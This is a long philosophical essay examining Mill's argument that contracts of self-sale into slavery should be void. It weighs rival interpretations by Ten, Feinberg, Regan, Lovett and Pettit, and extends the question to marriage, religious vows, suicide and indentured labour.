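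The usual reply is that refusing to enforce a slavery contract forces no one, and this is almost entirely right for a man who wants to give himself away without payment. He can still serve his chosen master for life, and no official will tell him to think for himself, whereas Rousseau's citizen has to obey whether he likes it or not. Riley remarks that non-enforcement has "the practical effect of a prohibition", since buyers will not pay for a contract they cannot enforce. But this man asks for no payment, so he can still have nearly everything he wanted.

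The law denies him only the inability to leave, which he wanted. For some people that is a real disappointment, just as a vow may mean more to a monk if he cannot take it back. To this extent Hollis is right that Mill's rule keeps a man free against his wishes. But this is very different from Rousseau's compulsion, because the man never has to use the freedom he did not want. People who wish they had no vote are in a similar position where voting is optional.

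In the letter to Henry George, as Pérez Salazar quotes it, Mill went beyond non-enforcement and suggested making it "a penal offence to enter into" the labour contracts that he counted as slavery. The threat of prosecution for signing one would be compulsion in the sense that the liberty principle restricts, so Mill could not reply that the law forces no one. To defend the proposal, he would have to show that these contracts harmed people who had not agreed to them, or else accept that Hollis's comparison was fair.

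## The slave who changes his mind

If a man sells himself into slavery and never regrets it, the courts don't have to enforce the contract, because nobody has to make him obey. In *Mill on Liberty*, Ten considers a man who agrees to perpetual slavery but after a few years detests his condition, and the work is damaging his health. He refuses to obey further orders, and his owner asks the law to compel him.

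Ten observes that a court that enforces the contract does more than permit the owner to harm the slave, because it uses sanctions to help him do it. He suggests that Mill may have wanted "harm to others" to include at least some cases where one person harms another under an old agreement but against the other's present wishes. On this enforcement reading, refusing to recognise the contract would protect one man from another, and so would not be paternalism.

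Ten offers it only as a possibility and admits that the case is not clear. The slave consented once but no longer does, so his case falls between that of a boxer, who still consents when his opponent hits him, and that of the victim of a street attack, who never consented.

The enforcement reading makes good sense of Mill's fifth step, that nothing can be presumed in favour of the slave's position because he does not stay in it voluntarily. Dworkin dismissed this step as irrelevant to the choice to sell. But if the law is limiting what the owner can do to the slave years later, it matters a great deal whether the slave is staying willingly. However, Mill never mentions harm by the owner. He introduces the sale as an agreement that injures the person who makes it, and his fourth and sixth steps are about the seller's liberty. The enforcement reading therefore explains why the contract is void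 better than it explains the reasons Mill gives.

### What the owner loses when the contract is void

On this reading, a person may still lawfully serve another for life, as long as he does so willingly. Feinberg thinks that even an owner who has paid in advance needs enforcement only as protection in case the slave changes his mind.

Recognising the contract would also give the owner a defence if he were charged with false imprisonment for locking up the slave, or with assault for beating him. Feinberg says the slave's advance consent, if legally valid, would work like a blank cheque. An owner with high walls and a few guards might never need a court's help to keep a slave, so besides declining to return runaways, the state must treat his use of force as a crime, which the liberty principle plainly allows.

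Enforcement would affect other people too. Feinberg imagines organised manhunts, runaways returned in irons, and prosecutions of anyone who helped a slave escape or kept quiet about where he was. The people prosecuted would not have been parties to the contract. These effects are good reasons against enforcement, but a state could avoid some of them by pursuing only the slave. The enforcement reading therefore still depends on the harm to him.

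### Tenants, borrowers and slaves

A tenant who agreed to pay rent may no longer want to pay it, and a builder who agreed to finish a house may want to abandon it halfway for a better job. If objecting now is enough to make enforcement count as harm to others, courts harm people whenever they enforce a contract against someone who no longer wants to perform it, and Mill's general rule that people should keep their engagements seems to fail.

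Ten replies that preventing harm to others is never enough by itself to justify interference, because one must also weigh the advantages of interfering against the disadvantages. A tenant who has to pay loses some money, and if courts never made tenants pay, few people would let a house. The harm to an unwilling slave is very grave, and Ten thinks it is reason enough to refuse to recognise the slavery contract.

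Because Ten's argument depends on how serious the harm is, he would enforce a milder "slavery" contract that came up for renewal often and limited what the owner could demand without the slave's consent at the time. If the term were 13 weeks, a slave who changed his mind after two would have to serve another 11. That is unpleasant, but not very different from what other contracts require.

Mill might not have accepted this contract. Pérez Salazar explains that the labour contracts Mill called slavery in his letter to Henry George ran for a fixed term, after which the workers could go home or settle. Ten's contract would be shorter and less demanding, so the letter does not refute him, but it suggests that an end date alone would not have satisfied Mill.

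Weighing harms also raises some of the same difficulties as counting free years. If courts refuse to enforce self-sales, Feinberg's benevolent seller cannot raise ten million dollars for medical research, and some patients may go without a cure. If their loss counts, courts should perhaps enforce a sufficiently valuable sale.

Ten could avoid this by asking who has to justify the use of force. The owner wants the state to compel a competent adult, which the liberty principle allows only to prevent harm to someone else. Future patients would lose a possible benefit if such sales were unenforceable, but the slave does not harm them by leaving. The owner, however, has paid, so he can complain that a slave who leaves and keeps the money harms him, much as a landlord can complain about a tenant who stays without paying.

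### Returning the price

The libertarian Murray Rothbard proposes a remedy for the owner in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, which Mises Daily published online as *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*. He holds that courts should enforce a contract only when breaking it means keeping someone else's property. In his example, Smith agrees to obey the Jones Corporation for the rest of his life in return for $1,000,000. Smith may leave whenever he likes, because he cannot transfer control of his will. He can transfer money, however, and the corporation paid him on condition that he serve for life, so he must return the million with interest. The corporation gets nothing for the service it expected, since Rothbard thinks anyone who relies on a mere promise takes the risk that it will be broken.

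Rothbard's claim about the will is open to the same objection as Seneca's remark about the slave's mind, but his remedy does not depend on that claim. A follower of Mill could say that the slave harms the buyer by keeping the money, and that making the slave repay it hurts him much less than making him serve.

Repaying the whole price would often be unfair to the slave. Suppose the buyer pays $10 million for what both sides expect to be 40 years of service, and the slave leaves after ten. If the slave returns the full price, the buyer will have had ten years of free work. If we ignore interest and value each year equally, the slave should return $7.5 million.

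The benevolent seller could not return even that, because the buyer paid the money to somebody else. Taking it back from a sick widow's children would harm people who had broken no agreement. If the seller handed over $50,000 a year from his wages, he would need 150 years to clear the debt. A court that forced him to work until he had paid would return him to servitude, though perhaps under a different master.

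Rothbard's theory allows buyers an even stronger hold. He would enforce performance bonds, in which a person agrees to pay a fixed sum if he breaks his promise. In medieval and early modern England the sum was usually double the original obligation. A buyer could therefore demand a bond for twenty million dollars, which would discourage most slaves from leaving. Rothbard regrets that English courts stopped enforcing such penalties in the seventeenth century. If a state voids self-sales but enforces unlimited debts in their place, the slave gains very little.

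So some buyers will lose their money, but the law has not necessarily wronged them. A buyer who knew that no court would enforce the contract paid for the chance that the slave would stay, and he could have offered less or paid by the month. He would have a much stronger complaint if the slave had never meant to serve, or if the legislature had changed the rule after he paid.

### Consent to being compelled

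The buyer has a better argument, which does not depend on the money. He can say that the man agreed to serve and to let the buyer force him to serve if he later objected, so his objection changes nothing.

Feinberg's account of personal sovereignty supports the buyer here. Feinberg holds that when someone voluntarily gives up the right to change his mind, and later just as voluntarily wants it back, the earlier choice governs. His main example comes from Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and years later he asks.

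Feinberg thinks the wife has a plain duty to refuse, because her husband wanted to guard against exactly this change of mind. He adds that she might still be right to break her promise out of pity if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable. On this view the runaway slave is bound by his agreement, and if the courts should leave him alone, it must be for other reasons, such as the manhunts.

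Ten needs to show that a person cannot give this kind of consent in advance and for good, at least where someone else will use force on him. A boxer who has signed up for ten rounds and gives up after three may forfeit his fee, but his opponent may not go on hitting him. Even if he had signed a clause telling everyone to ignore him when he asked to stop, most of us would expect the referee to end the fight. The Russian, by contrast, loses only land he had chosen to give away, and nobody uses physical force on him.

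This rule doesn't condemn Odysseus's crew, who rightly kept him tied up while he begged for release. The Sirens had clouded his judgement, and the crew untied him once the danger had passed. The slave in Ten's example has a clear head and has learned what slavery is like by living it. Feinberg could reply, correctly, that stopping the fight still deprives the boxer of some authority over his own future. Ten's reading has to accept that loss.

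### Regan's later selves

There is a more radical way to deny that the slave agreed to his enslavement. The American legal philosopher Donald Regan, drawing on Parfit's work, argued that a person who changes in the right way becomes, for some moral purposes, somebody else. His example is a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, has a serious accident, and is no longer the sort of person who would risk his future for a small present gain. On this view, the careless rider has harmed another person, his later self, so the state may require helmets without departing from Mill's principle.

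If the slave who hates his condition is a different person from the man who signed, he never consented, and the buyer's argument fails. Ten rejects this defence. On his own reading, the same man consents and later withdraws his consent. That reading therefore covers a slave who regrets the sale the next morning, before his character could change. It also gives the state no reason to interfere with the motorcyclist, because nobody is holding him to an agreement.

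Ten's first objection concerns people who change in only one respect. Regan describes a man who commits both embezzlement and an unrelated assault. A decade later he has become honest but is as violent as ever, and Regan would punish him for the assault alone. Ten replies that this verdict is easy to state about a single person. If there are two people, the state cannot imprison the violent one without also imprisoning the other, who shares all his desires and interests. Similarly, a fine for riding without a helmet may stop the rider from keeping promises unrelated to motorcycles, which on Regan's view seems to punish an innocent promise-maker.

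The second objection is that, on Regan's view, a rider who dies instantly harms only himself, because he leaves no later self to regret anything. Terry Kogan, who adopted Regan's position, accepted this result for suicide. Ten argues that it must also hold for every fatal risk, and for brain damage so severe that the victim can never form new values, which would mean the state could protect people from broken legs but not from death.

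Helmet laws are even harder to justify by this argument. Suppose 100 riders without helmets have serious crashes, and 40 die while 60 survive, all changed by the experience. If helmets would have saved 30 of the dead, a helmet law raises the number of injured later selves from 60 to 90. Helmets also make many injuries milder, which counts in favour of the law, but each life saved counts against it. Ten calls this implication "surprising but inescapable".

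In the abstract of *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983), a revised version of the essay that Ten criticised, Regan wrote that he had reached "no general conclusions" that he had "much confidence in".

Dominic Wilkinson (2023) revived the idea in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, a paper about patients who refuse treatment. He avoids dividing a person into two by treating the connection between earlier and later selves as a matter of degree. In one of his examples, a man in his twenties lets a dice roll decide that doctors should never resuscitate him, then collapses at fifty, having long forgotten the decision. Wilkinson thinks the case for overruling this man is stronger than the case for overruling someone whose choice will harm him next month. Applied to self-sale, his principle would protect a slave in his thirtieth year of slavery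 more than one in his first, though both may want to leave equally badly. Wilkinson also concedes that his view may be more permissive of choices that threaten immediate death than of choices that leave the person alive but harmed.

A similar difficulty affects Ten's own reading. Feinberg describes a patient who agrees to brain surgery knowing it may leave him docile and unable to start any project of his own, and he holds that the decision is the patient's. Suppose a buyer will pay only for slaves who have had this operation. They will never refuse an order, so no court will have to force them to obey, and the owner will never harm them against their present wishes. The enforcement reading gives no reason to object, although these slaves have lost more than the man in Ten's example, who could come to hate his condition. Ten might accept this, since he thinks Mill lets people run risks that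 could destroy their faculties. Anyone who finds the operation worse than the contract needs a different explanation of why self-sale is wrong.

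## Whether the fault is that the sale is permanent or that it is total

Selling oneself into slavery is permanent, because the seller can never withdraw, and total, because the sale covers every part of his life. Ten cites both features together to explain why slavery differs from the other sacrifices of freedom that Mill tolerates. But perhaps one of them would be enough, and how far Mill's argument extends depends on which one it is. If the fault is permanence, the argument also casts doubt on many gifts and vows, and if it is totality, on even a short period of complete servitude.

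It helps to compare commitments that have one feature without the other.

| Commitment | Duration | Scope | Another person's power | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sale | Permanent | Total | Unlimited | None |
| Gift of a kidney | Permanent | Partial | None | None after the operation |
| One year of slavery | Temporary | Total | Unlimited for the year | None until the year ends |
| Ordinary employment | Temporary | Partial | Limited to the job | Resignation |
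| Total obedience at will | As long as the person likes | Total | Unlimited while it lasts | Leaving at any moment |

### Permanence without totality

A woman who gives her brother a kidney can never have it back, yet hardly anyone thinks the law should stop her. Mill's third step does not describe her, because she can still use her liberty in everything else she does. The fourth does not either, because she has not defeated the purpose of leaving her free. The fifth fits her better, since she will have one kidney whether she likes it or not, and so her remaining in that condition is no evidence that it suits her. But this is no reason to interfere, because nobody has to use force to keep her in that condition.

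If a woman promises to give a kidney but changes her mind the night before the operation, no decent court would order surgeons to take it, although the promise covers only a small part of her life. The wrong seems to lie in compelling her to go through with it, and that objection disappears once she has willingly given the kidney, even though the gift is then irreversible.

Permanence alone is not what makes selling oneself into slavery objectionable. Lovett (2009), in *Mill on consensual domination*, gives the examples of a man who sells a valuable painting and cannot reclaim it later, and of people who take on heavy, irreversible obligations by having a child. Mill would not let society forbid either. Even a permanent promise about one's own future conduct, which the sale of a painting does not involve, can be unobjectionable. An engineer may promise to keep a former employer's trade secret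 for as long as it remains secret, and courts enforce such promises without anyone comparing her to a slave.

### Totality without permanence

Suppose a man sells himself for one year, with no right to leave before the year ends. The third step is false of him, because he gets his liberty back after twelve months and so does not give up all future use of it. The fourth is at best half true, since he has suspended the purpose of his freedom but not defeated it for good. If Mill's argument rested only on these two steps, it would not apply to this contract.

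Most people would still want the contract to be void, and the fifth step explains why. If the man wants to leave in March and his owner can hold him until December, his staying is no evidence that his position is good for him. Even Ten would enforce a short, renewable "slavery" contract only if it limited what the owner could demand.

Being unable to leave for a while is not always objectionable, however. A patient under a general anaesthetic makes no choices and cannot withdraw until she wakes, but this is acceptable because the surgeon may do only what she agreed to. In Mill's day a merchant sailor had to obey his captain day and night, could not leave in mid-ocean, and risked prison if he deserted in port. His position is harder to defend, but a ship at sea needs someone in command, and the law put some limits on what a captain could do to his crew. Neither defence applies to the one-year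 contract, because the owner may order anything, for any reason.

Lovett gives another argument against totality, imagining a man who builds up his obligations gradually. The man has children, buys a large house, takes a demanding job to pay for it, and then buys expensive cars to get to the job. Each decision is reasonable, but eventually other people's claims leave him no more freedom to act than a slave has. If the fault in self-sale were the amount of freedom lost, Lovett argues, society would have to check every new obligation to see whether it took the person over the limit, which Mill would have hated.

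This is a good argument against counting lost options, but it is less damaging to the idea that slavery is total. The overworked father can sell the house or change jobs, and he decides how to bring up his children. His creditors and his employer each have a claim to part of his life, but none of them can give him orders about the rest. Lovett anticipates this kind of reply. He says Mill could exempt a core of special freedoms that nobody may give away, but would need an independent argument for treating them as special, which Mill does not supply.

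The last row of the table is more decisive. A man might obey a friend in everything, from what he eats to whom he marries, but be free to stop whenever he likes. His obedience is total, but none of the three steps counts against it. He has not given up the future use of his liberty, because he uses it each morning when he decides to carry on. His decision to stay is some evidence that the life suits him, as it would be for anyone else.

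The third and fourth steps therefore require the sale to be both permanent and total, or nearly so, while the fifth requires only that the person cannot leave.

### Mormon marriage and the freedom to leave

The closest example in *On Liberty* to total obedience that a person can leave is Mormon polygamy, which Mill discusses at the end of the fourth chapter. The Mormons had settled in Utah after mobs killed their founder and drove them out of their earlier homes. Many people in Britain said it would be right, if it were convenient, to send an expedition to make them conform, and one writer proposed a "civilisade" against polygamy. Mill disliked polygamy as much as anyone, and described it as "a mere riveting of the chains of one half of the community" that released the other half from any obligation in return.

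He nevertheless opposed the use of force, though he accepted that missionaries could go and preach against polygamy. His reasons depend on the facts of the case. The wives had consented as much as wives did elsewhere, given that custom taught women to think marriage "the one thing needful". The Mormons had moved to a remote place and were not attacking their neighbours. They allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied, or at least Mill required them to. And the women had not asked other countries for help.

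Mill also points out that nobody was asking other countries to recognise these polygamous marriages. This makes the case more like the slavery passage than it first appears, because in both he would let people live in subjection if they chose to, without requiring his own country's courts to uphold it. The polygamous wife has accepted something Mill compares to chains, but unlike the slave, she may leave. This is good evidence that he cared more about whether a person could leave an arrangement than about how much of their life it covered.

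Mill's discussion of polygamy in Utah is not conclusive evidence, because it concerns whether outsiders should interfere. Someone can oppose invading a country and still think that its laws are unjust and that its own people should change them. Mill never says that Utah's legislators were right to permit polygamy, or that a wife's freedom to leave made the marriage acceptable.

Leaving a community is also different from leaving a husband. A woman who wanted to end her marriage but stay near her parents gained little from a right to leave the community. If she did go, she faced a journey of hundreds of miles, perhaps without money or her children. Donner, in *Autonomy, tradition, and the enforcement of morality* (2009), criticises Mill for offering these women only polygamy or exit. She thinks he viewed the Mormons from too far away. He attacked his own society for expecting everyone to want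 the same things, yet did not find it odd that so many young Mormon women apparently wanted the same unusual kind of marriage.

Donner also points out that such a community, if it fears losing members, may educate its children so that they cannot imagine another life or could not manage one. She argues that Mill's principles forbid this, because he held that children have a right to an education and that the state should make parents provide it. She thinks his theory is sound but that he applied it badly.

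Her criticism is right, and it affects how one should read the fifth step. If a wife has no money, no skills that anyone outside will pay for and no idea that other women live differently, her commitment can be irrevocable in practice even though the law lets her leave, so her staying shows very little.

### Suicide

Suicide is more permanent and more total than any contract. A slave might still escape, or outlive his master and be freed by the next one, but a dead man makes no more choices. If giving up all future liberty were enough to make an act objectionable, suicide would be the clearest example.

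Mill never says whether he thought so. Ethics of Suicide's *John Stuart Mill*, an introduction to a selection of his writings, reports that none of his works discusses the ethics of suicide. He had reason to think about it, since his close friend Eyton Tooke killed himself in 1830, as did Mill's brother George in 1853. His *Autobiography* also recalls that during a long depression in his early twenties he often asked himself whether he was bound to go on living. *Utilitarianism* refers only in passing to the poet Novalis, who had recommended simultaneous suicide under certain conditions. The philosopher Elijah Millgram suggests that Mill kept quiet because he would have lost readers by taking either side in such a fierce debate. That is plausible, but it does not tell us which side he would have taken.

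An essay of 1838, in which Mill reproduced parts of a draft penal code for India, provides a little indirect evidence. Under the draft, anyone who helped a competent adult to commit suicide faced between two and fourteen years in prison. If the person who died was a young child, or was insane or drunk, the helper faced death or a life sentence. The code also treated killing a person who had agreed to die as a lesser crime than murder, so long as the killer had not used threats or deception and the victim understood the choice. A soft paternalist would approve of these distinctions, though not necessarily of imprisoning the helper when the choice was sound. But Mill's interest in the code does not prove that he agreed with every penalty in it.

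The steps of Mill's slavery argument point to different answers about suicide. Suicide fits the third step exactly and seems to fit the fourth. The fifth cannot apply, because it concerns the position a person is in afterwards, and the dead are not in any position. Ethics of Suicide says that suicide might be wrong because it limits freedom, or permissible because someone who no longer exists is neither free nor unfree. Someone who thinks the third and fourth steps are enough must either condemn suicide or explain why slavery is different. Someone who relies on the fifth can explain that the slave goes on living in a condition he cannot leave, under a master who can keep him there, while suicide puts nobody in that position.

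### Lifelong religious vows

A monk who promises to obey his abbot until death also means his commitment to be permanent and nearly total. In most countries today the state does not enforce such a vow. If he leaves after twenty years, the church may say that he has sinned, but the police will not bring him back, so in law his vow is much like an agreement to obey for as long as he chooses.

In medieval England, the law treated a monk who had taken the same vow as dead for the purposes of property, so his heirs could inherit while he was still alive. If he ran away, the king's officers could arrest him and return him to his monastery. His position was much closer to a slave's than a modern monk's is, because no one may force a monk today to stay, even if he said the same words with the same sincerity.

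Mill's rule for slave contracts would allow the vow but not its enforcement. It would also restrict the other monks, since he says neither law nor opinion should hold a person to a self-sale. Elsewhere in *On Liberty* he lets people avoid someone whose self-regarding conduct they disapprove of, if they think it necessary for their own good. So the monks may refuse a deserter's company, but they may not set out to punish him. For a man of seventy with no savings and no friends outside the monastery, avoidance could be enough to keep him there. His vow would then be irrevocable in practice, like the marriage of a Mormon wife who had nowhere to go.

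Even the medieval monk was better protected than a slave, because his abbot had to govern by a written rule and answered to superiors who could correct him. A slave owner can decide for himself what to order and whom to punish. This difference has nothing to do with how long the commitment lasts and little to do with how many parts of life it covers.

### Subjection to another person's power

Lovett thinks this kind of power is what makes slavery wrong. He asks us to imagine a kindly master who seldom gives orders. If liberty is the absence of interference, as Lovett believes Mill held, this master's slave may have a good deal of it. He may have more than the overworked father, and even more than he had before the sale, if his life then was miserable enough. In that case he has not abdicated his liberty, and Mill's third step is false. Yet something still seems wrong with the slave's situation.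 Lovett says this is because the master could interfere whenever he pleased, so the slave is free only with the master's permission.

Philosophers call subjection to such power domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that slavery may be the clearest case, and lists the power of tyrants over their subjects and of men over women in patriarchal societies as other standard examples. Republicans, meaning followers of a tradition that goes back to Rome rather than members of a modern party, hold that being free means being safe from domination. The leading modern republican is Philip Pettit, who recalls in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that he and Lovett have called their joint work a "republican research program".

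If "liberty" means freedom from domination, the third step is true of every self-sale as soon as it takes effect, however gentle the master is. The fourth step also makes sense, because people are allowed to dispose of themselves so that they can live by their own decisions, and a slave's decisions stand only as long as his master allows. The fifth step is about leaving, which is not quite the same as power but is connected to it, because a servant who can leave has some control, though often not much, over how his master treats him.

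The objection to domination also handles most of the cases well. It applies to a year of slavery, and even to a week if the owner may do as he likes, but not to giving away a kidney or selling a painting. Nor does it apply to suicide, which puts nobody in another's power, or to surgery, because a surgeon must answer for what he does to an unconscious patient. It applies to an ordinary job only if the employer can treat workers as he pleases and they cannot afford to resign. It applies to obedience at will unless the person really could stop.

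However, a man might consent to domination even though he understands that his kind master may turn cruel. If the law voids the sale to save him from this, it seems to protect him from his own informed choice, which is hard paternalism again.

Lovett looks for an answer in Mill's later book *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where Mill considers the claim that wives accept their husbands' rule voluntarily. Mill replies that many wives do not accept it, but that a wife who complains is at the mercy of the man she complains about. Those who do accept it have learned from childhood to live for others, depend on their husbands for every pleasure, and can hardly achieve any social ambition except by marrying. Mill therefore finds their consent unsurprising, and he denies that it makes the husband's power harmless. His remedy is to open other occupations to women, so that they need not accept marriage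 on whatever terms men offer. Lovett points out that this is not paternalism, because it takes no choice away from anyone.

The same defence does not work for self-sale, because Mill does approve of taking that option away. A better defence is that the buyer's liberty gives him no claim to power over another adult, and the seller's consent does not oblige the state to create that power.

Lovett believes that Mill changed his mind between the two books. Lovett reads *On Liberty* as permitting domination by consent, except for slavery, so long as the consent is genuine and the person can withdraw it. This reading fits the Mormon case, but it does not account for a passage shortly after the one on slavery, where Mill refers to "the almost despotic power of husbands over wives". Mill says that wives need the same rights and the same legal protection as everyone else to remove this evil completely.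 He does not say that easier divorce would be enough, so he already objected to the power itself in 1859.

### Whether Mill was a republican about freedom

Pettit wrote that Mill, like Bentham, was not concerned with making people less exposed to the power of others. Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, shows that this was a mistake. *On Liberty* begins with patriots who tried to limit a ruler's power over the community, and Mill says that "this limitation was what they meant by liberty". In *The Subjection of Women*, he observes that people under a long-established power first complain only of its oppressive use, not of the power itself. Pettit has since accepted that *The Subjection of Women* is about domination as well as interference. Ayshford (2022), in *John Stuart Mill*, goes further and calls Mill a "neo-Athenian republican". He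 traces the supposed gulf between liberals and republicans partly to Berlin's lecture on the two concepts of liberty.

Beaumont finds that Mill and Pettit still disagree about people who would like to dominate others. Pettit does not count it as a loss of freedom when a legitimate law stops them. On Beaumont's reading, Mill thinks that they do lose a freedom, though they do not become anyone's subjects. In a speech of 1870, Mill joked that some people might call him no lover of liberty because he would not let kings hang their subjects at pleasure. He said the liberty he stood for was "the equal liberty of all". Mill therefore need not deny that a law voiding a contract of self-sale deprives the buyer of something he wanted.

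Some people object to the kindly master without saying that his slave is unfree. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, keeps the ordinary idea of freedom as non-interference and argues that domination lowers the quality of a slave's freedom even when a benevolent master leaves him plenty of it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, objects to having another person as one's master without tying that objection closely to freedom. Either view may be correct, but the republican view fits Mill's third step better, because only it makes that step literally true when the master is kindly.

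The evidence for the republican view is mixed. Mill says in the bridge example that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and by that definition a slave with a kindly master may have plenty of it. Mill probably had no single definition in mind, and the slavery passage probably relies on a stronger idea of liberty than the bridge example does.

Domination does not explain everything either. The contracts of perpetual service that Blackstone accepted bound a servant for life without giving his master unlimited power. If a judge reviewed every order such a master gave and punished any cruelty, the servant would be in much less danger than a slave. But if he came to hate the work after five years, he would still have to do it for another thirty, and Mill's fifth step would apply to him as fully as to any slave. A republican can answer that the servant is still dominated in one respect,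 because only his master can release him and no judge will make the master explain a refusal.

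## Marriage, service contracts and how long the law may bind a person

Few people in Mill's England were in danger of selling themselves into slavery, but most adults married, usually for life, and many workers signed contracts they could go to prison for breaking. Mill says his reasons for voiding a self-sale are "evidently of far wider application", and he turns next to marriage and personal service. If his argument is sound, it should help settle how long the law may hold a wife to her husband or a labourer to his employer, and what it may do to them if they leave.

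In *On Liberty*, Mill says that people bound by an engagement that concerns no third party should be able to release one another from it. Even when only one of them wants to leave, he thinks that perhaps every engagement, except those about "money or money's worth", should allow some freedom to withdraw.

The rule that parties may release each other from an agreement follows from the liberty principle, independently of the slavery case. If both want to stop and their decision affects nobody else, forcing them to continue protects no one. English law nevertheless did not let couples end a marriage by mutual consent. The divorce court that opened in 1858 granted divorces chiefly for adultery and turned couples away if they had arranged the case between them.

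Withdrawal by one side is harder to justify because the other still wants the engagement to continue and may have relied on it, so Mill needs the argument about slavery here.

### Humboldt's rules

Mill cited Wilhelm von Humboldt in support of easier withdrawal, and also took the motto of his essay from him. In *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, Humboldt argued that the state should protect people's security and leave their positive welfare to them. He wrote the book in 1791, but trouble with the censors delayed it, and it was published in full only in 1852, after his death. The English translation appeared in 1854, so the work was still new to Mill's readers when he cited it.

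Humboldt gives the state two duties concerning promises. It should enforce valid ones, and it should keep people from binding themselves by "too oppressive restrictions". He would make it easier to dissolve a contract only if the contract concerns the person, and his rules vary with the kind of contract:

- A contract of slavery is invalid from the start, because it makes the promiser a mere tool of someone else.
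- Either partner may dissolve a marriage at will.
- A less intimate engagement that still restricts a person, such as a contract of service, binds for a fixed term and lapses unless the parties renew it.

In the argument Mill reports, marriage is the most important of the valid engagements but should be the easiest to leave, because it fails in its purpose unless the feelings of both partners are in harmony with it. A man can dig a ditch for an employer even if he would rather be elsewhere, but forcing a spouse to stay does not make a marriage loving.

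The rule for service contracts also fixes the problem Mill identifies in his fifth step, that a person's staying is no evidence that his position suits him. Suppose one cook signs for ten years and another signs for one year and renews nine times. The first chooses once, before she knows the household, so her staying afterwards proves little. The second makes ten choices, and she makes nine of them after she has worked there.

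### Expectations and children

Mill had once held a view very like Humboldt's. Pérez Salazar quotes a private essay that Mill wrote for Harriet Taylor, probably in 1832, when she was married to another man. In it, Mill argued that marriage should depend "for its continuance upon the wishes of the contracting parties". Pérez Salazar thinks Mill was probably trying to persuade her to divorce. She stayed married until her husband died in 1849, and she married Mill two years later.

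By 1859 Mill thought that Humboldt had made the question too simple. Mill argued that someone who encourages another person to plan part of her life around his carrying on as before takes on an obligation to her. Other considerations may outweigh this obligation, but he cannot ignore it. If a marriage has produced children, both parents also have obligations to them.

Mill denies that these obligations require anyone, including an unhappy spouse, to fulfil the contract "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party". He distinguishes legal from moral freedom to leave. Humboldt held that such obligations should make no difference to legal freedom, and Mill says that they should not make much. But Mill thinks they make a great difference to moral freedom. A man who leaves a sick wife and three small children may be doing something very wrong, and his friends may tell him so, but a court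 should not order him to go on living with her.

Mill does not say what legal difference he would allow, but another passage in the same chapter of *On Liberty* suggests one. If idleness or some other avoidable cause keeps a man from supporting his children, Mill says it is "no tyranny" to force him to, even by compulsory labour if nothing else will work. The law could therefore let a father leave his marriage and still hold him to his duties as a parent. This is consistent with the slavery exception, because neglect harms the children, who did not consent to it.

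Mill also leaves a spouse who walks out more open to disapproval than someone who escapes after selling himself into slavery. He says neither law nor opinion should enforce a self-sale, but he calls a spouse who leaves without proper thought for others "morally responsible for the wrong". Pérez Salazar suggests that Mill mentioned opinion in the slavery passage because he knew how polite society would have treated Taylor if she had divorced. That is possible, but if Mill was thinking of her, it is odd that he left divorced people open to moral blame later in the same paragraph.

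Permission to leave would have helped most wives little unless other laws changed too. Pérez Salazar quotes lines from *The Subjection of Women* in which Mill says that a wife who left could take neither her children nor any property. Her husband could force her to return, or let her go and seize whatever she earned.

### Deciding before experience

In the *Principles*, Book V, Chapter 11, Mill gives his fullest explanation of why he distrusts long engagements. He presumes that people are the best judges of their own interests, but makes an exception for competent adults who try to decide "irrevocably now" what will be best for them at some distant time.

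As in the fifth step of the slavery argument, if a person has no power to withdraw from a contract, his keeping to it is no evidence that it benefits him. The only other evidence is that he signed it, but he may have done so when he was young and had no real knowledge of what he was undertaking, and Mill calls the presumption this supports "commonly next to null". Mill applies this argument only to promises to continue doing something for ever or for a long period, not to promises "to do some one thing". His main example is marriage.

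Mill does not conclude that every lifelong engagement should be void. He says the law should be "extremely jealous" of them and should refuse to recognise any whose obligations the person could not competently judge. If it does recognise one, it should take every precaution to ensure that the parties acted with foresight. Because it does not let them revoke the engagement themselves, it should release them if they make a sufficient case "before an impartial authority".

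Under this scheme an unhappy wife has to convince a judge, while under Humboldt's rule she need only declare that the marriage is over. A judge can hear what her husband and children stand to lose, but he also has to decide whether her reasons are good enough, and Mill usually distrusted that sort of judgement about other people's lives. *On Liberty* is closer to Humboldt, since it says that obligations to others should make little difference to legal freedom.

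The argument from inexperience is weaker for some people, such as a widow of fifty who marries again and already knows a good deal about marriage. She cannot know what this husband will be like at seventy, but she understands and accepts that risk. If the law should still release her when the marriage turns out badly, the better reason is that it would otherwise hold her against her will in a marriage she now knows from experience is bad for her. Ignorance on her wedding day cannot be the reason, so to that extent the marriage case favours the enforcement reading over the soft-paternalist one.

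### Chinese labourers under contract

In a letter to Henry George dated 23 October 1869, printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVII*, Mill extended his objection to cover paid work by "coolies", a term for Asian labourers who went abroad under contracts that bound them to an employer. That August, an editorial in Harper's Weekly, an American magazine, had defined a coolie as "a Chinese slave, bound for a longer or shorter time". Congress had banned importing coolies from China in 1862.

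Mill wanted "the most stringent laws" against bringing in immigrants under contracts that tied them "to the service of particular persons". He called all such obligations compulsory labour, and therefore slavery. He objected that a man had to go on serving a particular master whether he still wanted to or not. He was not objecting to permanence, since these contracts ended after a term of years, and he did not mention how much of the labourer's life they covered. This is strong evidence that it is the fifth step, about remaining voluntarily, that extends his argument beyond slavery.

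Mill also had another motive in the letter. George had written a newspaper article on the economics of Chinese immigration, and Mill agreed with him that large-scale immigration would lower American wages. Mill also wrote of the Chinese as having "a lower grade" of civilisation, though he thought that American schools might raise their children to the level of other Americans. He did not want to shut Chinese immigrants out, but he expected that without these contracts their numbers would be too small to lower wages much. So the proposal was partly a way of limiting immigration, and not simply a defence of the labourer's freedom.

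Pérez Salazar argues that Mill was not being paternalistic, partly on the grounds that servile labour distorts the labour market and harms other workers who never agreed to the contracts. *On Liberty* gives this argument mixed support. Mill says that someone who loses out to a competitor has no right to be spared the loss, unless the competitor used force, fraud or treachery. But he also says that having many children in an overcrowded country is "a serious offence" against other workers, because it drives down their pay.

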